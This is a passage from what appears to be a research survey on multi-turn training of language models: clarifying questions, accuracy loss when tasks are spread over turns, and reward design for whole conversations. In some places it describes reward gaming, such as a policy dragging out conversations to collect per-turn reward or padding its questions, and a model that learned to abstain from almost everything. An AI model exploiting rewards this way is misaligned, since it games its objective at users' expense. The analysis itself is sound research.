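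In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three of the same models simulated office tasks in 300 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues measured rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The two teams used different tasks and set-ups and got different rates, which is a reason not to treat any single asking rate as a property of the model.

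Gulati and colleagues also measured how long an answer stays useful by interrupting agents at set points and supplying the missing information. When the goal of a tool-use task was missing, supplying it 10% of the way through gave a success rate of 0.78, compared with 0.40 if it was never supplied. Supplying it at 30% gave only 0.50. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but supplying it at 90% gave 0.25, worse than the 0.33 without it. In the unscripted sessions, the models that asked questions first did so 43% to 50% of the way through on average, which is too late for most missing goals.

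The companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to say why GPT-5.2 asks so much more than Gemini 3 Flash. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training always suppresses questions. It also means that a remedy has to address both asking too little and asking too much. *When and What to Ask* (2026) scores premature answers separately from questions asked when the model already has the information it needs. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied software tasks, found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the extra answers filled the model's input with irrelevant material. Its trained model, CLARITI, solved as many tasks as GPT-5 (about 37%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

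### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues call their remedy double-turn preferences because each label also depends on the exchange after the question. To produce the labels, they used short factual questions that several annotators had answered, often differently because they interpreted the question in different ways. Each answer represents a simulated user who wants that answer.

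For each question, the model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model plays each user and responds to each clarifying question, and a third writes the final answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who then get the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies immediately, and it wins ties. The higher-scoring reply in each pair is preferred, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

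Suppose four annotators gave the same answer and a fifth gave another. A direct answer that matches the majority scores 0.8. A question that separates the two readings scores 1.0 if the model then answers all five annotators correctly, so the question is preferred. If the model gets one of the majority's answers wrong, the question also scores 0.8, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The labels therefore depend on whether this model can use the user's reply, as well as on whether the request is ambiguous.

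Zhang and colleagues first trained models that always ask a question. Training on double-turn preferences gave F1 scores (a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the annotators') of 32.8 for Llama 2, 36.5 for Llama 3 and 33.9 for Gemma, compared with 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when an existing reward model trained on single replies ranked the questions. Looking ahead clearly helped to pick better questions. But both versions always asked, so this comparison can't show whether single-reply labels make a model ask too rarely.

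The more relevant models could choose between asking and answering. Double-turn training raised the share of requests on which Llama 2 asked from 12% to 56%, and its F1 from 21.3 to 24.3. Labels that take the next exchange into account can therefore make a model ask more. The model was less good at choosing when to ask, as its decisions matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its own answer was right, with 61.9% against 55.4%. None of the baselines learned from single-turn preferences between a question and an answer, though that comparison would test the conjecture most directly.

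The user in these conversations was simulated and had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, but others could still have hinted at it. This may be one reason asking also helped on questions with only one annotated answer. The method looks just one exchange ahead, whereas CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating more of the conversation. Another approach, a contrastive form of DPO, trains on pairs in which a model asks or answers at the wrong moment.

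### Learning which questions to ask

In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues extended the idea to conversations with several questions and tested the result on people. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details, and had a model rewrite what was left as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but was told not to volunteer anything. It then wrote a final description $y$, and its reward was the share of the $k$ hidden details that $y$ contained:

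$$r(\tau) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y),$$

where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if an LLM judge found detail $i$ in the description and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the assistant with a GRPO-style update, using a group of 32 conversations for each request.

This reward is closely related to the value of information. Let $W(h) = \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$ be the best result the assistant can expect after history $h$. The value of question $a_t$ is then the expected rise in $W$ from one history to the next, and over a conversation with $q$ questions the intermediate terms cancel:

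$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{q} V(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[W(h_q)\big] - W(x).$$

Rewarding the final description rewards the total value of the assistant's questions, because $W(x)$, the best the assistant could do with the request alone, doesn't depend on them. This holds as long as the assistant writes a nearly optimal description from what it has heard. This reward also covers a longer horizon than the one-question rule of Dong and colleagues.

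When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained version recovered 13.6% and the untrained version 14.8%, so the improvement came from the dialogue and not from better guessing. When the assistant could decide for itself when to stop, the trained versions usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number of questions. Unsurprisingly, training with a fixed number had given them no practice at deciding when to stop. Training with a simulated user who might lose patience didn't help, even in tests with impatient users.

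In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs with either the trained or the untrained assistant, over 456 rounds. In each round they wrote a request, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they liked. With the trained assistant they answered 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. The dialogue also moved the generated image closer to the target, raising cosine similarity by an average of 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. These gains are small in absolute terms, and the study did not establish whether people were more satisfied with the images.

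The assistant in the study had to ask a question at every turn until the person stopped, so the experiment tested which questions it asked, not whether it knew when to ask. Its questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Each round contained 267 words of dialogue instead of 195. The training reward counted recovered details and did not penalize length, so the assistant could increase its reward by fitting more into each question.

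## Why does accuracy fall when a task is spread over several turns?

An assistant that guesses too early could still do well if it revised its guess once the user supplied the missing details. To test whether models do this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) gave them the same information either all at once or over several messages. Accuracy fell sharply when the information came in pieces.

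### Cutting an instruction into shards

The researchers started from 600 instructions in existing single-turn benchmarks. These covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of documents. GPT-4o split each instruction into "shards" that each hold one piece of information, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand.

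In one of the maths problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the hourly rate, the target and the melting. The answer is 5 hours, but an assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will get 3.

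GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the shards, reveals at most one per message, and rewords each to fit the conversation. The system scores each answer the assistant commits to, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. The assistant therefore gets several attempts, but only one in the single-turn version. It is not told in its instructions that more information is coming.

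In a control condition, a single prompt lists all the pieces of the instruction, called shards, as bullet points. Models kept 95% of their original score on average with this list but only about 61% in conversation, so information lost in splitting the instruction explains little of the drop. The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs per instruction. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

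The drop depends on the kind of task. When a simulated user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate two sentences at a time, their scores did not fall. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### How large is the loss?

Later papers usually quote the 39% drop from the abstract of Laban and colleagues' paper. Its introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score, so the two figures can't be for the same average.

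The 39% is a relative loss. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score in conversation by the score on the original prompt, then averaged these ratios across tasks. The mean over the 15 models is 61%, a loss of 39%. With this method, a small drop from a low score can count about as much as a large drop from a high one. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 7.6 to 3.4 on summaries counts almost as much as its fall from 64.1 to 25.9 on database queries. Averaging the raw scores in the same results table gives about 67 for the original prompts and 40 in conversation, a fall of 27 points. The 90% is closer to what the stronger models score on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

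The researchers also split the loss into two parts. For the ten scores $S$ that a model gets on one instruction, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. Moving from one prompt to a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. This suggests that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

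That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, every run scores 0 or 100, so an instruction that the model gets right in two runs out of ten already has an aptitude of 100. If a model's chance of solving each problem falls from 95% to 60%, its aptitude stays at about 100 and nearly all of the decline appears as unreliability, even though the model has become worse at every problem. Separating aptitude from unreliability does show that models seldom fail an instruction in every run, and that trying again in a new conversation often works.

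Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, does not solve the problem. With the temperature at zero for both the assistant and the simulated user, unreliability was still around 30 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o when given the whole task in a single prompt.

### Early answers and what the model builds on them

Attempting an answer too early may be one cause. In Laban and colleagues' code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the assistant first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This comparison doesn't hold the problem constant, so some of the difference could arise because assistants tend to answer certain problems earlier.

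The comparison of reply length is better controlled, because it ranks ten runs of the same model on the same instruction. The runs with the shortest replies beat those with the longest on five of the six tasks, by 10% to 50%. Longer replies probably contain more assumptions that can mislead the model later. Answers also got longer as conversations went on, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a single prompt. In the summarizing task, models cited the first and last batches of documents more than the middle ones. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to the latest batch and 8% to each of the second and third.

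More direct evidence comes from two attempts to help the model by repeating what the user had said. One added a final message that restated all the shards, and the other repeated all the earlier shards in every message. The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| | Original prompt | Shards in one prompt | Conversation | Conversation + final restatement | Conversation + repetition every turn |
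|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final restatement contains everything in the one-prompt version, and the model has already had several chances to answer, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same shards in a single prompt. Forgetting what the user said can't explain this part of the loss, because the restatement repeats it. The difference is the earlier conversation, most of which the model wrote itself.

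*Breaking Contextual Inertia* reaches a similar diagnosis with a different method. Its researchers collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, although the model could usually solve the problem from a single prompt, and asked GPT-4o to find where each went wrong. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the failures to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to a new mistake in the last reply. The final answer also resembled the reply before it about as closely in failed conversations as in successful ones. The researchers call this tendency to reuse earlier reasoning, whether good or bad, contextual inertia. The percentages are rough because they depend on GPT-4o's judgment, but they are consistent with the restatement experiment.

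### Is the simulated user at fault?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the early guess as reasonable behavior. A model that has learned to be helpful answers the most likely version of the question, and a real user would object if the guess were wrong. The simulated user never objects and only supplies the next detail, which the model may take as approval.

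The paper's remedy adds a second model, a mediator, between the user and the unchanged assistant. For five problems per task, another model compares a failed conversation with the single prompt that would have worked and writes general rules for turning such a conversation into such a prompt. The mediator uses these rules to rewrite each new conversation as one complete request, which is all the assistant receives. GPT-5.2 scored 48.5% in conversation without the mediator and 72.6% with it. Its reported average with the full prompt was 92.7%, although the four task scores in the paper's table average 91%. GPT-4o-mini rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 56.5% with a memory tool that stores facts about the user.

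Liu and colleagues also argue that no amount of scaling could close the gap. They write the chance of a response $R$ given the conversation $C$ as a sum over the intentions $I$ the user might have:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C).$$

A bigger model may improve the first factor, the ability to carry out a known request. But if the user has left something out, the paper argues, no model can recover it from $C$. This is true early in a conversation, but by the last message of a sharded conversation the user has stated everything, and the mediator recovers the request from the same transcript. One of the mediator's generated rules tells it to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. This removes the model's earlier guesses from its input, so the improvement fits the idea that models rely too much on their own earlier answers at least as well as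 it fits a mismatch of intentions. The paper also describes the loss as a constant 60%, but models kept about 60% of their performance in the original experiment.

The objection to the simulated user is still partly right. Real users often correct assistants, as seen in the Bing Chat and WildChat logs, and they don't always reveal information in small pieces. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who reproduced benchmark questions in a chat gave the whole instruction 34% of the time. They answer that their conversations are easier than real ones in other ways, because the simulated user never gives up or changes its mind, and always supplies everything the task needs. They also split 31 instructions into two to eight shards and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini got lost with as few as two, so the drop in accuracy doesn't depend on a user who reveals information unnaturally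 slowly.

Explicit corrections don't remove the problem either. In a second test in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, the user gives a complete maths problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% of these problems, compared with about 85% of the problems in the original maths benchmark when it got all the shards in a single prompt.

### Did single-turn training cause it?

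The original experiment can't show why accuracy falls. It tested finished models that their developers had trained in different and mostly undisclosed ways, and it didn't compare any of them with a version trained on whole conversations.

In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the single-turn explanation. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on single-turn maths problems, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. After training, the models were more likely to answer incomplete questions outright, as the explanation predicts. But their accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 17.0% to 26.1% for the smaller model and from 35.4% to 47.2% for the larger, which the researchers attribute to better maths skills.

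Wang and colleagues change the training data by having a stronger model remove one or two conditions from some of the problems, making them unsolvable. For these problems, the reward is 1 if the reply asks a question, discusses the problem, hedges or refuses, and 0 if it attempts an answer. Accuracy in conversation then rose to 32.8% and 55.4%. They describe this as a 75% improvement over standard reinforcement learning, but by their figures, 75% is the gain over the untrained models. The average gain over standard reinforcement learning is about 22%.

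Each training example in ICPO is still a single prompt followed by a single reply, and the reward doesn't depend on any later message. A model can evidently learn from a single-turn objective to delay answering, as long as the training data include requests it shouldn't answer yet.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RLAAR, a method that trains a model on whole conversations in which a problem is revealed in pieces, called shards, over several turns. The model gets one reward at the end of each conversation. Training starts with complete problems, moves to two shards, and adds another whenever the model's recent rewards reach 80% of their single-turn level, up to five. In 10% of the conversations, the system withholds some of the shards and rewards the model only if it abstains from answering.

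After training, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in conversation rose from about 51% to 61%, while its accuracy with all the shards in one prompt stayed at about 81%. The share of one-prompt accuracy that it kept in conversation rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. When the system withheld shards, the model recognized that it couldn't yet solve the problem 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5% before training.

In an experiment with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the results depended heavily on the abstention reward. Training on whole conversations with a reward only for correct final answers raised the share of accuracy the model kept from 58.8% to 64.3%, but lowered its abstention rate on unsolvable cases from 23.0% to 17.4%. That reward didn't penalize an early guess unless the guess spoiled the final answer. With the abstention reward and shards missing from 10% of conversations, the model kept 71.9% of its accuracy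 and abstained in 68.4% of unsolvable cases. With shards missing from half of them, it abstained in 92.8% of unsolvable cases but kept only 27.4% of its accuracy, because it had learned to abstain from almost everything. The abstention reward also required only the word "Abstain", so it didn't teach the model to say what was missing.

### Copying the model's own single-turn answers

Other repairs use the fact that the model can already solve these problems from one prompt. The method in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, RLSTA, trains only the last reply. It keeps only conversations in which the model does worse with the history than with a single complete prompt. It then adds what the researchers call a single-turn anchor to the reward. Let $G$ be the number of replies that GRPO samples for one history, and $R_v$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A reply $m$ earns

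$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G}\,R_s, \qquad R_s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}\big(m_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, m_{<t}\big)\Big)^{1/|m|},$$

where $x_{\text{full}}$ is the complete request in one prompt and $m_t$ is the reply's $t$-th token. $R_s$ is the reply's typical per-token probability under the original model, given that prompt alone. It can't exceed 1, so dividing by $G$ ensures that a correct reply never scores below the group average as long as at least one reply in the group is wrong.

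With anchored training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on sharded maths problems rose from 63.8% to 85.7%. Plain GRPO on the last reply, without the anchor, reached 80.3%, so most of the gain came from practice on multi-turn histories. When the user corrected wrong values, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than the anchored version (83.6% against 82.2%). On programming, which the model had not practised, accuracy rose only from 31.2% to 35.0%. The researchers also tested CollabLLM, which scores replies during training by simulating the rest of the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B's multi-turn maths score barely changed with CollabLLM, from 44.3% to 43.3%, but rose to 65.4% with the researchers' own method. This comparison favours their method, because the model trained with it had practised on the same kind of sharded problem.

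Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use no rewards in *Found in Conversation*. They first fine-tune the model on example conversations in which the assistant delays answering, or asks for a specific missing detail, until the user has given all the information. The final answers in these examples are correct answers that the model itself wrote from a single prompt.

In the second stage, the original model acts as teacher and the model in training as student. The teacher sees all the shards in one prompt and writes an answer. The student holds the conversation turn by turn, writing its own intermediate replies, and then reads the teacher's answer as if it were its own final reply. For each token position $t$ in the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of positions in that answer, training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions of the next token:

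$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{Y}} D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\big).$$

$D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. The student's earlier replies affect the loss only as context, and no gradient flows through them. The table shows accuracy on the sharded maths benchmark.

| Model | Shards in one prompt, before training | Conversation, before | Conversation, after |
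|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

After training, the models' multi-turn accuracy reached 92% to 100% of their original one-prompt accuracy. However, training lowered the smallest model's one-prompt accuracy from 60.2% to 52.6%. One-prompt accuracy for the other four changed by no more than 4.4 points. With a little extra fine-tuning, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool calls.

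Learning to put off answering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% with prewritten intermediate replies and to 71.7% when the student wrote its own. The 11.7-point gap between those two results measures how much covariate shift lowers accuracy here.

These results weaken the case that fixing this particular failure requires conversation-level rewards. Chen and colleagues use none, and neither ICPO nor RLSTA scores anything that happens after the reply in training. But the benchmark makes the failure easier to fix. Every sharded conversation has an equivalent single prompt to learn from, and the simulated user provides every missing detail whether or not the assistant asks for it, so an assistant can succeed by waiting. When the user reveals only what the assistant asks about, as in the photograph experiments of Pranav M R and colleagues,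 the choice of question affects the outcome, and no ready-made final answer can teach the assistant which question to ask.

### Newer models and retrieval

Stronger models still lost accuracy over several turns in 2026, as GPT-5.2's results with and without the mediator show. The size of the loss also varies considerably. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, September 2026) applied the sharding method to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. It tested ten models, with seven search methods and without search, on 750 questions that require combining facts from several documents, for a total of 1.5 million simulated conversations.

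The average F1 score fell by 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Both drops are well below 39%, though the tasks are different and the answers are much shorter.

Much of this smaller loss came from rewording the question as shards, rather than from spreading it over turns. Without search, average F1 was 4.0 points lower in the conversation than on the original question, but 2.5 points of that drop also appeared when the models saw all the shards in one prompt. With BM25, a search method that matches keywords, the rewording lowered F1 by 11.7 points. The conversation then recovered 5.2 of them, because each new message gave the system another chance to find the right document. Search engines are more sensitive to wording than language models are, so rewording can do more harm with search than the original control condition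 suggested.

Handa and Azad found that the conversation scored 11.6 points lower than the single question even when both had retrieved every document needed.

Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although the gap between its good and bad runs nearly doubled. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest-scoring model in the study but no longer among the strongest available, lost 5.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on complete questions but about the same in conversation.

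## What can serve as the reward for a whole conversation?

The sharded maths problems had right answers, so a program could score the end of each conversation. Most conversations with an assistant have no answer to check, but the multi-turn objective still requires a numerical reward $r(\tau)$ for each one. Researchers have based it on people's preferences, users' ratings, what the conversation achieved, or the judgments of LLMs.

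### Choosing the next reply

The best-known early preference data for chat compares single replies. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation gave about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data grew to about 118,000 comparisons. For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in dialogues averaging 3.9 turns. Meta's reward models took the earlier turns as input along with the reply.

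The shared history makes the comparison easier. Anything the history adds to the score is the same for both replies, so it cancels in $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, and the rater only has to judge two messages. Long histories also did little to reduce the accuracy of Anthropic's reward model, which was somewhat higher on the first exchange and roughly constant after that.

People often disagreed about which reply was better. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers made the same choice as the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model also matched its annotators 63% of the time overall, with 81% agreement when they had called one reply significantly better but only 55% when they were unsure.

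When raters compare two replies, they choose before seeing what either leads to, and nobody continues the conversation from the rejected one. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), the labels took into account how emotional-support and persuasion conversations would develop after each reply. Two annotators judged 160 pairs of replies for each task. When they disagreed with the labels, they had often called a tie, which the researchers suggest is because people can't foresee how a conversation will develop.

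Developers still rely heavily on rewards for single replies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting each conversation to the user's first message and judging the model's reply against a fixed reference reply. In the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the reward model receives the whole conversation history but also compares one reply with a reference. Neither score depends on the user's reaction to the reply.

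### Fitting a reward model to finished conversations

The alternative is to have raters compare two complete transcripts. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) did this to evaluate chatbots, before anyone used such comparisons to train large language models. Each worker first compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak bot, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who didn't prefer the human conversation. Lang and colleagues later trained on comparisons of whole lessons.

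The Bradley–Terry formula works for transcripts as it does for replies. A network $R$ reads all the messages from both sides and outputs one number, and the probability that a rater prefers conversation $\tau_A$ to $\tau_B$ is

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_A) - R(\tau_B)\big).$$

The network learns from the raters' choices the same way a reward model for single replies does, and a win rate of $w$ corresponds to a score gap of $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$.

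In the football conversation, suppose that 60% of raters prefer a right guess to a conversation that opens with a clarifying question, and 90% prefer the clarifying question to a wrong guess. The gaps in score are then $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ and $\ln 9 = 2.20$. With the wrong guess at 0, the question scores 2.20 and the right guess 2.60. If guesses are right with probability $p = 0.6$, guessing averages 1.56, which is less than 2.20, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to ask.

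However, the break-even point is now $p = 0.84$, compared with 0.67 under the original scores. The score gaps measure how consistently raters agree, not how much the user gains. A small flaw that every rater notices can lower the score more than a serious one that half of them miss. Touvron and colleagues partly addressed this for single replies by asking annotators how strongly they preferred their choice. They subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap in the training loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. This trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between replies when the preference is stronger, and the same loss could be used on transcripts.

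### Where the comparisons come from

Few public datasets contain human choices between whole conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, point out that in the common preference datasets most pairs are single-turn or differ only in the last reply. The datasets that do cover whole dialogues are small or specialized:

- For *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 turns. After each pair of conversations, they chose the better one on eight qualities.
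- Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *InterMT*, collected 32,459 sets of human preferences on dialogues that mix text and images. The labels cover both single turns and whole conversations, but AI agents wrote the user's side as well as the assistant's.
- Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, released 200 spoken calls about booking or changing a flight, with 1,606 comparisons. In each comparison, the caller had the same task but spoke to a different agent, either one of four AI systems or a person.

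MUSIC filled the gap with synthetic pairs of conversations. It had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the opening of an existing conversation twice, playing both user and assistant for up to five turns. In the version meant to lose, the assistant secretly changed each request into a similar one and answered that instead. MUSIC added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones to train a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

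They then used the reward model to choose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the synthetic pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test, also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%. No people judged the conversations, and Gemini both wrote the training pairs and judged the results. The losing conversations in those pairs all had the same artificial fault, so the method teaches the reward model little about subtler differences, such as whether an early question was worth asking.

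### Why conversations are harder to compare than replies

Two conversations diverge as soon as the assistant's replies differ. One user may ask a harder follow-up, lose patience or change the subject. Because the user's messages then differ between the two conversations, a reward model comparing them can give the assistant credit for an easy user. Starting both conversations from the same request, as Züfle and colleagues did, removes only the differences that exist at the start.

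Conversation length can be a misleading cue. Züfle and colleagues also used recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated the conversations afterwards. When one conversation came from the most successful group and the other from the least successful, the longer one was the more successful 83% of the time. In the flight calls, raters judged the agent in the shorter call more capable 65% of the time. A reward model that learned from friendly chats to favor length would therefore tend to rank customer calls in the wrong order.

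Reading two transcripts also takes much more effort. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) limited conversations to three to five turns to avoid overloading its raters, which excludes the long exchanges where the choice of signal matters most. Anthropic's method got about four labels from one conversation, whereas comparing two finished conversations gives one label.

Chen and colleagues found that reward models learned people's turn-level preferences better than their whole-conversation preferences. But a model trained on whole-conversation labels predicted turn-level preferences better than a model trained on turn-level labels predicted whole-conversation preferences, so whole-conversation labels may still be worth collecting even though they are scarcer.

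### Ratings and satisfaction

The person who had the conversation can judge whether it met their own needs, which an outside rater can't. In one example from *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), the user gave a dialogue 1 for how much they liked it, while outside raters gave it an average of 3.67. The user also gave it 5 for consistency, so they disliked it for some other reason, which a rater reading the transcript could easily miss.

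Most users never give a rating, so researchers try to estimate satisfaction from logs. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) combines a five-point score from a language model with signs of thanks or complaint in the user's next message. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses a model to judge whether the user of a coding agent was satisfied at the end of the conversation.

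These estimates of user satisfaction are unreliable. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that GPT-4 predicted satisfaction relatively poorly, even with three worked examples in its prompt. One of the paper's own examples of a satisfied user is someone who learns that their dates aren't available, declines to try others and says thank you, even though the booking failed. Users who give up without saying so leave even less evidence. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) instead estimates how a particular user would rate a reply from that user's past ratings and conversations. This accounts for people who are always polite or always critical, but it needs a history for each user.

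### Outcomes and hidden goals

A business often has a more direct measure of success. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward by an event such as a resolved support case, a completed task or a purchase. The reward is zero until the event happens, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later successes worth less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a case resolved after the second reply gets a reward of 0.95, and one resolved after the tenth gets 0.63. The discount therefore works much like the telephone systems' one-point penalty per turn.

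A company can collect outcomes such as purchases and closed support cases from real use, without anyone reading the transcripts. But a customer may later regret a purchase, and a support case can close because the customer gave up. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on six simulated negotiation tasks, where the outcome is easy to define, and not on records of real customers.

In simulated conversations, the judge can be given the user's goal. *When and What to Ask* gives its judge the hidden answer and a list of the missing details. During the conversation, the judge gives −2.0 for answering too early, −0.8 for a question that covers none of the missing details, 0.8 if it covers at least one, and 1.0 if it covers them all. At the end, it checks whether the answer is right. Knowing the goal lets the judge recognize a useful question before the user replies, which Anthropic's crowdworkers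 could not do for another person's conversation.

The reward values still shape behavior in ways the designer may not intend. If the rewards add up over turns and three details are missing, asking about them one at a time earns 2.4, while asking about all three at once earns 1.0. A policy could therefore learn to draw out the conversation unless the designer limits the number of turns or penalizes each one. This kind of reward also requires someone to write down the goal beforehand, which real users don't do.

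### How often LLM judges agree with people

For conversations without a known goal or outcome, most researchers now use an LLM judge. The survey by Li and colleagues cites over 80% agreement between LLM judges and people on MT-Bench, but MT-Bench dialogues have only two turns. Four more recent benchmarks measured agreement on other kinds of dialogue: *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) on spoken dialogue, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) on programming, *ToolTurns* (2026) on agents that use software tools, and *ES-MemEval* (2026) on emotional support. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some figures are weighted to give partial credit for near misses, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

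| What the judge had to decide | Benchmark | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply meets a written requirement | *Audio MultiChallenge* | 0.87 (best judge) |
| Whether the agent completed the task | *ToolTurns* | 0.68 |
| How natural the dialogue is | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.70 |
| How coherent the dialogue is | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.51 |
| How good the dialogue is on five qualities | *ToolTurns* | 0.53 |
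| How good the emotional support is | *ES-MemEval* | 0.57 and 0.19 (two systems) |

The kappa of 0.19 is partly an artifact, because people rated that system almost uniformly high, which leaves little variation to measure. Judges do best on narrow questions with a definite answer. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 answered specific questions about spoken conversations and matched the majority of five experts 89% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time.

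Choosing the better of two whole conversations is much harder. On the image-and-text dialogues of Chen and colleagues, models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini matched human choices only 50% to 55% of the time, whether they compared single turns or whole conversations. On the flight calls, the raters agreed with one another about the more capable agent 84% of the time, but the judges that Züfle and colleagues tested mostly did no better than always picking the shorter call. On pairs of conversations between strangers, two of the judges chose whichever came first about 90% of the time. These were open models of at most about 30 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

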